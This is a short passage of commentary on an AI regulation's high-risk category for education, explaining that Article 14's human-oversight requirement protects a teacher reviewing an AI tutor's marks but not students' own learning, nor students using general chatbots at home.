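The provision covers only a small part of the problem, whatever the date. In education, the high-risk category includes systems that decide on admissions or evaluate what students have learned, including those that use the results to steer a student's learning. An AI tutor at a school that assesses students and chooses their next lesson could fall under it. Even then, Article 14 protects the judgement of the person overseeing the system, such as a teacher who reviews its marks. It doesn't require that students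 can do the work themselves afterwards. It probably wouldn't protect a student who gets homework solutions from a general chatbot at home.
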